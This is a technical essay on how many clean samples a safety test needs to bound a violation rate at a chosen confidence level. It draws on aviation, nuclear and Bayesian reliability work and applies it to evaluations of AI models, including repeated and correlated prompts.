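When planning a test, an evaluator can run the exact formula backwards, from the bound they want to the number of samples it takes. For a target rate ε and a confidence parameter δ, a clean sample brings the upper bound down to ε if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

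The shorter expression on the right never gives too few samples, as Bopardikar and Srivastava note in *Scenario Approach for Robust Blackbox Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2018). At a target of 1% and 95% confidence, the exact expression gives 299 samples and the shorter one 300.

| Target rate ε | δ = 0.05 (95%) | δ = 0.01 (99%) | δ = 10⁻⁶ (99.9999%) | δ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 132 | 263 |
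| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 | 2,750 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 | 27,618 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 | 276,297 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million | 27.6 million |

The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of a false bound, and in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the target rate. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence cuts δ by a factor of 50,000 but takes only about 4.6 times as many samples. Cutting ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

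Most existing tests are large enough for a target of 1% but not for 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight evaluation suites for language models, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% target at 95% confidence. None has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, not a set of harmful requests. A model with a violation rate of 0.1% would answer all 520 prompts of AdvBench, one of the most widely cited suites, without a violation 59% of the time.

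### When high confidence is expensive

Each tenfold cut in δ adds about 2.3/ε samples, since ln 10 is about 2.3. At a target of 1%, that means about 230 more samples. This is almost no extra work if a program generates and judges the responses, but it is a lot if an expert must spend an hour reviewing each long run. One person would need seven or eight weeks to review 299 runs, and about eight months to review 1,375.

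Sometimes the evaluator can't collect more data at any price. With n clean samples, the highest confidence level at which they can claim a rate of at most ε is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If none of 100 samples is unsafe, an evaluator can claim with 63% confidence that the system behaves unsafely less than 1% of the time. That confidence rises to 95% with 300 clean samples and to more than 99.99% with 1,000. An evaluator who has only 100 clean samples and wants 95% confidence can claim only that the rate is below about 3%.

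For rare events, the highest confidence a sample can support can be very low. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model's tools failed at random, at rates the experimenters set. The three lowest rates, 0.1% and below, covered 90 cells of 50 trials each, and none contained a failure. This is close to what chance would produce, since even at a rate of 0.1%, 50 trials contain no failures 95% of the time. Observing no failures in 50 trials therefore supports the claim "at most 0.1%" with only 5% confidence.

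### When high confidence is cheap

Engineers who work on scenario optimisation take almost the opposite view. They design systems such as flight controllers for uncertain conditions by drawing random conditions, called scenarios, and choosing the best design that meets the requirements in all of them. The design could still fail the requirements under a new condition, so the theory bounds the probability of that by ε with confidence 1 − δ, as a safety bound does.

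Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, says that values of δ as low as 10⁻¹² are common in this field and provide "practical certainty" for relatively little computation. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) tried the approach on a model of a Boeing 747 in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, and they call the confidence parameter "inexpensive to tighten".

Part of the reason is the logarithm, and part is specific to design problems. Calafiore gives this as a sufficient number of scenarios:

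$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+d-1\right),$$

where d is the number of quantities the designer can adjust. Suppose ε is 1% and d is 100. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 10⁻¹² then raises the number of scenarios from about 20,400 to about 25,300, an increase of only a quarter. Most of the scenarios are there to stop the design from fitting the sample too closely, and the extra confidence adds little to a total that is already large. An evaluator who tests a finished system isn't fitting anything to the sample, so the d − 1 term disappears and the same change in δ takes 9.2 times as many samples.

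Even in scenario optimisation, Calafiore notes, some design problems are impractical to solve with many thousands of scenarios. He proposes using fewer, so that each attempt has perhaps a 60% chance of giving a good design, then checking the result and trying again if it fails. With a perfect check, the chance of finding a good design within 23 attempts is above 1 − 10⁻⁹. But a realistic check also relies on random samples, so the designer still has to decide how many to use for it.

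In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) give a numerical example in which raising the confidence level barely lowers the bound. They took a mathematical model with uncertain parameters, drew 25,000 random parameter settings, and computed a lower bound on the share of settings for which the model misses its specification. The bound was 0.733 with 97.5% confidence and 0.73271 with 99.99% confidence.

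Those two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 97.5% is an average over ten repetitions of the experiment and the 0.73271 comes from a separate calculation. Within that calculation, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% still lowered the bound only slightly, from 0.7351 to 0.7327. The bigger problem with applying the example to safety tests is that the event is common, and a quarter of a percentage point hardly matters for a rate near 75%. When no sample is unsafe, the upper bound is nearly proportional to ln(1/δ), so raising the confidence from 97.5% to 99.99% makes it 2.5 times as large. With 25,000 samples, it would rise from 0.015% to 0.037%.

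A small δ is therefore easy to get when the evaluator can still choose the sample size and samples are easy to collect. It is hard to get when experts have to judge every run, and impossible when the sample is fixed and too small. Badings and colleagues point out that complete certainty would take infinitely many samples. Still, a small δ nearly always takes fewer samples than a small ε. The 1,375 clean samples that support a bound of 1% at 99.9999% confidence also support a bound of 0.22% at 95%. Reaching 0.01% at 95% would take about 22 times as many.

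The same pattern appears if the evaluator uses degrees of belief instead of confidence levels. Kaur calculates how many clean responses it takes to shift the odds between a given violation rate and half that rate. For 1% against 0.5%, 138 clean responses double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 915 multiply them by 100. For 0.1% against 0.05%, it takes about ten times as many responses.

### Formulas that waste samples

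All of these figures are based on the exact formula. A looser formula can require far more samples, which may partly explain the belief that high confidence is impractical. The table shows how many clean samples different formulas require for a target of 1%.

| Formula | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 299 | 1,375 | ln(1/δ)/ε |
| Hoeffding | 14,979 | 69,078 | ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) |
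| Chebyshev, largest possible variance | 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 1/(4ε²δ) |
| Chebyshev, variance at the target rate | 1,980 | 99 million | 1/(εδ) |

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that an average is far from its true value, using only the variance. A yes-or-no label has a variance of at most 1/4, so the observed rate in n samples differs from the true rate by ε or more with probability at most 1/(4nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for n gives the 50,000 samples in the table. The required number of samples is proportional to 1/δ, so making δ 50,000 times smaller takes 50,000 times as many samples.

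An evaluator can use fewer samples by taking into account that violations at a rate of 1% have a much smaller variance than 1/4. At 95% confidence, this requires fewer samples than Hoeffding's bound, but the number still grows as 1/δ. An average does need that many samples for very high confidence when the evaluator knows only the variance, but a count of independent violations needs fewer because the evaluator knows the whole distribution.

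Hoeffding's formula keeps the logarithm but depends on 1/ε², so it does worst at low target rates. For a target of 0.1% at 95% confidence, it requires 1.5 million clean samples instead of 2,995. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) also need on the order of 1/ε² samples, but for the harder task of estimating how often a program meets a condition to within ±ε, whatever that rate is. Estimating a rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 samples at 95% confidence, which is more than it takes to show that a rare violation stays below 1%.

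### Safe systems that fail the test

The sample sizes given so far apply only if the test finds no violations. Even a system that comfortably meets the target will occasionally violate the rule, and a longer test is more likely to include a violation. In the example of the imagined assessor, the safe systems have a true violation rate of 0.1%. They pass the 299-sample test 74% of the time but the 1,375-sample test only 25% of the time.

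A system whose violation rate is a fraction f of the target passes with probability about δ<sup>f</sup>. If the target is one violation in 100 responses, a developer who wants a 90% chance of passing at 95% confidence needs a system that violates the rule about once in 2,800 responses. At 99.9999% confidence, the system can violate it only about once in 13,000.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the traditional terms "producer's risk" for the probability of rejecting a good system and "consumer's risk" for the probability of accepting a bad one. The confidence parameter δ limits only the consumer's risk. In a test that allows no violations, the evaluator can lower δ only by adding samples, which raises the producer's risk.

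A longer test that allows a few violations avoids this problem. To allow k violations, the evaluator picks a sample size n large enough that a system with a violation rate of ε would produce k or fewer with probability at most δ. The table shows the resulting n for a 1% target and the chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes.

| Violations allowed | Samples, δ = 0.05 | 0.1% system passes | Samples, δ = 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% system passes |
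|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 1,375 | 25% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 1,661 | 51% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 1,905 | 70% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 2,126 | 83% |

At 95% confidence, allowing one violation requires 174 extra samples and removes most of the producer's risk for this system. Allowing violations increases the sample size by a smaller proportion at very high confidence. Allowing three violations takes about 2.6 times as many samples as allowing none at 95%, but only 1.5 times as many at 99.9999%.

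*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives a formula for this case that needs no computer search:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(k+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\sqrt{2k\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

This formula always gives enough samples but often too many. For three violations at 95% confidence, it gives 1,024 when 773 are enough. In larger tests, as k grows, the first term dominates and n approaches k/ε, so the confidence level has less and less influence on the sample size. Scenario optimisation's exact formula has the same form as the exact formula here, with each adjustable quantity after the first counting as one allowed violation.

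Systems with true rates closer to the target need much larger tests to pass reliably. A system with a true rate of 0.5% passes the 299-sample test only 22% of the time. If the evaluator takes 2,000 samples and allows 12 violations, the system passes about 79% of the time, and the confidence level is still at least 95%. Comparing two models takes even more samples, because both rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

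The evaluator has to decide how many violations to allow before the test, since raising that number after seeing a violation would invalidate the guarantee. For the gravest harms, allowing any violations may make no sense. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon once in 773 attempts, the 1% target was probably too lenient.

### Failure rates too low to test

The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, a problem aviation engineers faced long before anyone tested language models. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this figure as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft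 has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check a requirement of this kind by testing. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of one failure in 10<sup>10</sup> hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

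A test that stops at the first failure is also unreliable. If the engineers set the producer's risk at 5%, more than half the time such a test would accept a system ten times worse than required. Butler and Finelli show that waiting for three failures reduces the chance of accepting such a system, called the consumer's risk, to about 1%. With 10,000 copies, the test would then take 342 years on average.

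The formula for clean samples gives similar times. With 10,000 copies, 114 years without a failure would support the requirement at 63% confidence, 342 years at 95%, and about 1,580 years at 99.9999%. Even at 63% confidence, the test would take too long to be practical.

Faster testing helps only if the system handles few inputs in normal use. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second gets 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure rate per input must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could reach its expected first failure in 16 days if engineers tested ten inputs a second. They add that someone must check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel more easily than an aircraft maker can run thousands of flight computers, but this shortens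 the test without reducing the number of outputs they must judge. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which is about certifying AI agents, still cites Littlewood and Strigini on how many trials a very small failure probability requires.

Repairing faults as tests reveal them doesn't make the required testing practical either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from a program whose failure rate fell as programmers removed its faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault,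 so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation but reach much the same result. In their model, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure should assign a probability of t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t) to another t hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more. To expect a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours, the observer must therefore see 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A 95% confidence bound on the same median would take 4.3 times as long, which fits their remark that the two approaches generally agree to within an order of magnitude. Prior knowledge shortens the test only if it provides nearly all the confidence in the result. An observer who wants a median of a million hours after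 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

The software standard for airliners set no numerical failure rate for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods could not support one with enough confidence, and gave guidelines on good practice instead. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate, redundant mechanisms. Engineers can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands by testing, which takes 29,956 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46,050 at 99%.

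## How much confidence a safety decision needs

After 1,000 samples with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3%. If that bound is false, the confidence statement doesn't limit how high the true rate could be. Someone deciding whether to release the system may therefore worry more about the 5% risk of a false bound than about a 0.3% violation rate, which is the main reason to want more than 95% confidence.

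*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure could safely treat the true failure rate as 1 in 1,000. It was never clear how confident the assessors were or needed to be.

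### Doubt as part of the risk

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out when that reasoning holds. They start with an assessor who believes, with probability 1 − x, that a system's failure probability p is at most y, which leaves a doubt of x. A decision-maker wants to know the chance that the system fails on its next use, which is the average of p weighted by the assessor's probabilities.

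The assessor has not said how likely the different values of p are on either side of y, so Bloomfield and colleagues take the worst value on each side. If the claim is right, p is as high as the claim allows, which is y. If the claim is wrong, p is 1 and the system fails every time. The average is then

$$\Pr(\text{next use fails}) \;\le\; (1-x)\,y + x\cdot 1 \;=\; x+y-xy.$$

Doubt and failure probability play the same role in this formula, so each must be smaller than the figure the assessor wants to support. To support 10⁻³ by claiming that p is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor's doubt can be at most about 0.0009, which means 99.91% confidence. Claiming that the system is perfect would hardly help, since that claim would still need 99.9% confidence. A target of 10⁻⁵ requires more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence or that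 others would believe them if they did.

### The best confidence level for a clean sample

The table shows the combined figure, x + y − xy, for 1,000 clean samples, assuming for now that an evaluator can use δ as the doubt x and the upper bound U as y.

| Confidence level | Upper bound on the rate | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.30% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.46% | 1.45% |
| 99.9% | 0.69% | 0.79% |
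| 99.99% | 0.92% | 0.93% |
| 99.9999% | 1.37% | 1.37% |

At 95% confidence, nearly all of the 5.3% comes from the doubt. At first, raising the confidence level reduces the doubt by much more than it raises the bound, so the combined figure falls. Beyond about 99.9%, so little doubt remains that the bound rises by more than the doubt falls, and the combined figure increases.

The product xy is tiny, so the best level is roughly the one that minimises δ + ln(1/δ)/n. The derivative with respect to δ is 1 − 1/(nδ), which is zero when

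$$\delta=\frac1n,\qquad\text{and the combined figure is then about}\qquad \frac{1+\ln n}{n}.$$

For n = 1,000, this gives 99.9% confidence and a combined figure of 0.79%. Larger samples call for higher confidence because the bound is smaller, so less doubt is enough to exceed it. An evaluator needs 760 clean samples for a combined figure of 1%, but only 299 for a bound of 1% at 95% confidence.

This answer applies to the next use, or to the average rate over many uses. It changes if a single violation would be a disaster. Over m uses, the chance of at least one violation is at most m times the bound if the bound is true, and δ, the chance that the bound is false, is added only once. The total, δ + m ln(1/δ)/n, is smallest when δ = m/n, so the best confidence level is lower when the system will be used more. With 100,000 clean samples and 1,000 uses to come, the best level is 99%, and the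 chance of a disaster is at most about 5.6%. That limit would be 8% at 95% confidence and 11.5% at 99.999%.

Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, puts the chance of a violation on the next use after n clean trials at 1/(n + 2). For 1,000 samples that is about 0.1%, an eighth of the 0.79%. The figure is lower because Laplace started from a uniform prior and averaged over the whole posterior distribution, so he didn't have to assume the worst case. With his prior, 5% of the posterior probability lies above the 95% credible bound, but most of it lies only just above. The average rate in that region is 0.4%, so the region adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk, whereas assuming the worst case adds almost 5.

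### From a confidence level to a degree of belief

The table uses δ, a frequency of errors over repeated samples, in place of the doubt x, a degree of belief about one system. That substitution requires a prior. For example, if an evaluator knew that every system had a violation rate of 1%, the chance of a violation after 1,000 clean samples would still be 1%, more than the 0.79% in the table.

For the imagined assessor with 990 unsafe systems out of 1,000, each clean result had a 95% bound of 1%, but the doubt about that bound was 59%. Using 0.05 for the doubt in the formula gives a combined figure of 5.9%, while using the correct 0.59 gives 59%. The actual chance that a system with a clean result violates the rule on its next response is 0.9%, because the unsafe systems have a rate of 1.5%, just above the bound.

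Without a prior, an evaluator can still limit a related risk. Before the test begins, the chance that a system gives n clean responses and then a violation is p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This is small when p is high, because such a system rarely gets through the test, and small when p is low, because such a system rarely breaks the rule afterwards. It peaks at p = 1/(n + 1), and for every p

$$p(1-p)^n \;\le\; \frac{1}{e\,n},$$

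where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 samples the limit is 0.037%, or about one in 2,700.

Like a confidence level, this guarantee covers all the systems tested, not only those that pass. A regulator who tests many systems can get a limit for those that pass by dividing the guaranteed limit by the share that pass. If half of all systems pass a test of 1,000 samples, the average violation rate among those that pass is at most 0.074%. If only 2% pass, the limit rises to 1.8%.

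### How wrong a false bound can be

The weak point in the argument for very high confidence is the assumption that a system is certain to fail if the bound is false. This is implausible for a chatbot that has already given 1,000 clean responses. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their formula is conservative, and they mention a milder version for an assessor who is sure that the true failure rate p is at most 100 times the claimed bound y. If x is the probability that the bound is false, the average of p is then at most y(1 + 99x). With this cap, supporting 10⁻³ from a claim of 10⁻⁴ takes about 91% confidence, down from 99.91%. The required confidence therefore depends heavily on the cap, which Bloomfield and colleagues warn is harder to defend.

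They also show that doubt can matter even without assuming the worst case. Beliefs about a small failure probability p are usually skewed, since p cannot be below zero but could be many times higher than expected. They model these beliefs with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. For example, an assessor may think the most likely value of p is 0.003, well below a limit of 0.01. If they are less than about 67% confident that p is below the limit, the tail pulls the average of their distribution above it.

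To see whether real beliefs look like this, the researchers asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, but their beliefs implied an average failure probability right at 0.01. Twelve people judging one system is weak evidence, but it suggests that a claim made with 90% confidence can leave no margin between the claimed bound and the average.

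### Conservative Bayesian inference

A clean sample is evidence about how wrong the bound could be, because a very unsafe system would almost certainly have been caught. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this evidence without requiring a full prior from the assessor. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) sets out the procedure. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can justify. The analyst then considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs, updates each one with the test results, and reports the least favourable answer.

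Suppose that before any testing an assessor is 90% confident that the violation rate is at most 0.1%, and has no other beliefs about it. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after 300 clean responses, that the rate is at most 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, the rate within that range at which a clean sample is least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 1%, where an unsafe system has its best chance of looking clean. Bayes' theorem then gives

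$$\frac{0.9\times 0.999^{300}}{0.9\times 0.999^{300}+0.1\times 0.99^{300}}\approx 99.3\%.$$

After 1,000 clean responses the answer is 99.999%. These are degrees of belief, so the assessor can use them to get x.

The same method gives a better bound for the next use. Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior still has only two points. It puts probability 1 − x on the rate y and probability x on some higher rate z, where x is now the doubt before testing. In the original formula z was 1, but a single clean test rules that out. Clean tests make a very high z improbable, and a z close to y adds little risk. The worst z is therefore somewhere in between, and it moves down towards y as clean tests accumulate.

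In the main example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the failure probability is below 0.05%. Before any tests, the upper bound on the probability that the next use fails is 10%. It falls to 0.42% after ten clean tests, 0.089% after 100, and 0.054% after 1,000, by which point the initial 10% doubt hardly matters. If the doubt x is small and the number of clean tests n is reasonably large, the doubt adds roughly x/(e·n) to the claimed bound y. This addition is x times 1/(e·n), the limit from the calculation without a prior.

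This bound never falls below y, however many clean tests there are, because the worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at y. Bishop and colleagues find that too cautious. The bound can go lower if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. With a 50% belief in perfection, and still 90% confidence in the original claim, the bound reaches 0.019% after 1,000 clean tests. They think experts would be more comfortable with a belief in perfection than in some minute failure rate, at least for a simple, formally verified program. A belief in perfection would be hard to justify for a language model, which produces its responses at random and has no complete specification to verify against.

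The amount of testing the method requires depends on how much the assessor specifies about the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to priors with any number of intervals and to tests with failures. In one comparison, the aim is a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor specifies only how much probability the uniform prior puts below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, it takes 46,861, about ten times as many. This is because the uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability above 10⁻⁴, and in the worst case all of that can be concentrated at the most damaging rate.

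If the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two intervals, one failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no number of later successes will raise it. This happens because the worst prior places all the favourable belief on a perfect system, which the failure has ruled out. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the guarantee can be only as favourable as the stated beliefs allow. To avoid this result, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but imperfect.

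*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar trap. In its example, a monitor decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans, and it can err by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in ten billion decisions. The monitor then makes enough decisions without error to bring the assessor to 95% confidence in the required limit, after which it makes one error.

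If the log records only that an error occurred, a finite number of further error-free decisions restores the 95% confidence. If the log also records the type of error, confidence can fall to zero permanently, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor might practically never make that type of error. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁵. The less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion about the same behavior. An AI evaluator who counts violations without recording the kind of harm each involved could be misled in the same way.

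A result is also conservative only for the question the analyst asked. Bishop and colleagues point out that the worst prior for the next use is generally not the worst for surviving the next thousand uses, so an analyst has to search for the worst prior again for each new claim.

### Confidence levels in engineering standards

Engineering standards contain confidence levels, mostly for particular kinds of evidence. The best-known example is IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related computer systems, which sorts safety functions into levels by their permitted failure probability. Bloomfield and colleagues found several confidence levels in its 1998 edition. Its later edition and ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, add others.

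| Standard | Where the figure applies | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (1998) | Failure-rate data for hardware, and operating history | 70% |
| IEC 61508 (1998) | Examples of low and high effectiveness | 95% and 99.9% |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Example tables for software with a record of past use | 95% and 99% |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Claims that a component is "proven in use" | 70% |

None of these is a general rule for how sure an assessor must be that a system is safe enough. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 does not specify how confident an assessor must be that a system belongs at a given safety level. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) reproduce the sample sizes for 95% and 99% confidence from the standard's 2010 edition, but do not endorse those levels generally and note that others may suit a particular case better.

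To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a manufacturer needs 12 million hours without a failure at 70% confidence and only 30 million at 95%, according to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineer's explanation of the tables. The same record therefore supports a bound 2.5 times as high at 95% as at 70%. That difference may be tolerable for a mass-produced part whose behaviour engineers understand well. By the worst-case formula, though, 70% confidence leaves at least a 30% chance that the next use fails, and Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a limit of 10⁻² would need at least 99% confidence. Even in their milder log-normal example, the average exceeds the limit at 67% confidence, barely below 70%.

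British regulators came closer to making confidence a separate requirement. UK safety law already requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. After Sizewell B, members of an official study group suggested a companion principle, that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable. No regulator had adopted it by the time Bishop and colleagues wrote. But the nuclear industry's principles came to require independent "confidence-building" checks on safety software, and a British defence standard described high, medium and low confidence in words rather than numbers.

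### Confidence levels for AI systems

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that frontier AI had no standard in early 2025 for how much confidence was enough, so each developer had to decide for itself. It added that the required confidence should rise with the harm a system could do. A template safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on the European Union's Code of Practice and calls for "appropriate safety margins", a phrase that doesn't specify a number. In 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance for benchmark tests, and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".

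The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is more critical. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that AI developers' frameworks fall short of even the basic risk management standards of mature industries. That may be fair about risk management as a whole, but mature industries offer less guidance on what confidence level to require than the comparison implies, because their own standards don't specify an overall level.

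A bound on the violation rate is also only one part of the case for releasing a system. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to almost 5%. They expect such levels to be very hard to reach where a component depends on judgement about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case with many more components. The requirement might be less strict if several independent lines of evidence supported the same claim, so that the conclusion could still hold if one failed.

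## When the real confidence is lower than the stated one

The confidence parameter δ accounts only for random sampling error, not for a procedure that breaks the formula's assumptions. An evaluator may compute a bound at 99.9999% confidence from 1,375 clean responses, but if the judge misses half of all violations, the bound will be false far more often than once in a million.

The engineering standard IEC 61508 lists assumptions of this kind, which Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) reproduce in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. The tests must follow the same distribution as real use, they must be independent, and every failure must be detected. The standard also asks for more than 100 tests and no failures. A nuclear protection system can meet the independence and detection conditions fairly well. It resets after each shutdown, so every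 test starts from the same state. Failures are easy to recognise because the right response to a simulated accident is to shut the reactor down. A language model can also start each conversation afresh, but people often disagree about whether a response is harmful, and nobody has a full list of the requests that users will make.

### Repeated prompts and correlated tests

Suppose an evaluator picks 100 prompts at random, samples ten responses to each, and finds no violations. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.30% if the 1,000 responses were independent samples, but ten responses to one prompt give less information about that rate than one response to each of ten randomly chosen prompts.

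Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. It depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If all prompts have the same violation rate, ρ is 0. If each prompt either always or never produces a violation, ρ is 1. With n responses in total and m per prompt, the variance between prompts averages out over only n/m prompts, while the rest averages out over all n responses:

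$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\rho\,p(1-p)}{n/m}+\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The design effect is the factor in square brackets. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.5 it is 5.5, so the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. The 95% bound rises to about 1.6%, and the original bound of 0.30% has a real confidence level of about 42%.

The figure 182 is approximate, because the chance of seeing no violations in a sample depends on more than the variance. When violations are rare and ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 responses can be equivalent to between about 200 and 550 independent ones, depending on how the violations are spread over the prompts. The design effect is therefore too cautious here, which is the better way for a safety bound to err.

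A sample with no unsafe responses gives no information about ρ, because an observed rate of zero on every prompt fits any value of ρ. The evaluator can use a value from similar tests, or assume the worst case and count only the prompts, which gives a bound of 2.95% for 100 prompts. It is simpler to sample only one response per prompt from the start.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for AI agents that use tools to answer questions. They mostly ran each question 64 times and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. On the 53 easiest questions of the GAIA benchmark, GPT-4o with web search was right 22.7% of the time. An analyst who treated all 3,392 runs as independent would report a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. Mustahsan and colleagues report a margin of 8.7 points, about six times as wide.

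These values are for correct answers and may not carry over to violations, which are much rarer in most safety tests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each at a range of temperatures, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen stresses that 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label, but the other 72% to 82% got the same label all 20 times. The models refused between 79% and 93% of the time overall, so if the prompt had made no difference to the response, at most about a fifth of prompts would have shown such agreement. This suggests that ρ is high for refusals too.

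Larsen concludes that evaluators should usually sample each prompt several times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) goes further and argues that testing each prompt only once or a few times "systematically underestimates operational failure risk". Such testing does undercount the prompts that can ever produce a violation, which matters if users can retry a request until it works. But even one response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average violation rate, and a fixed budget for estimating that rate is best spent on more prompts. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 questions run four times each than with ten questions run 40 times each.

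Repeated runs do help a developer decide what to fix. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from a group at Princeton University, describes running 14 models five times on each task. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. Failures that recur on the same tasks raise ρ and make the sample less informative, but a developer can find and fix them.

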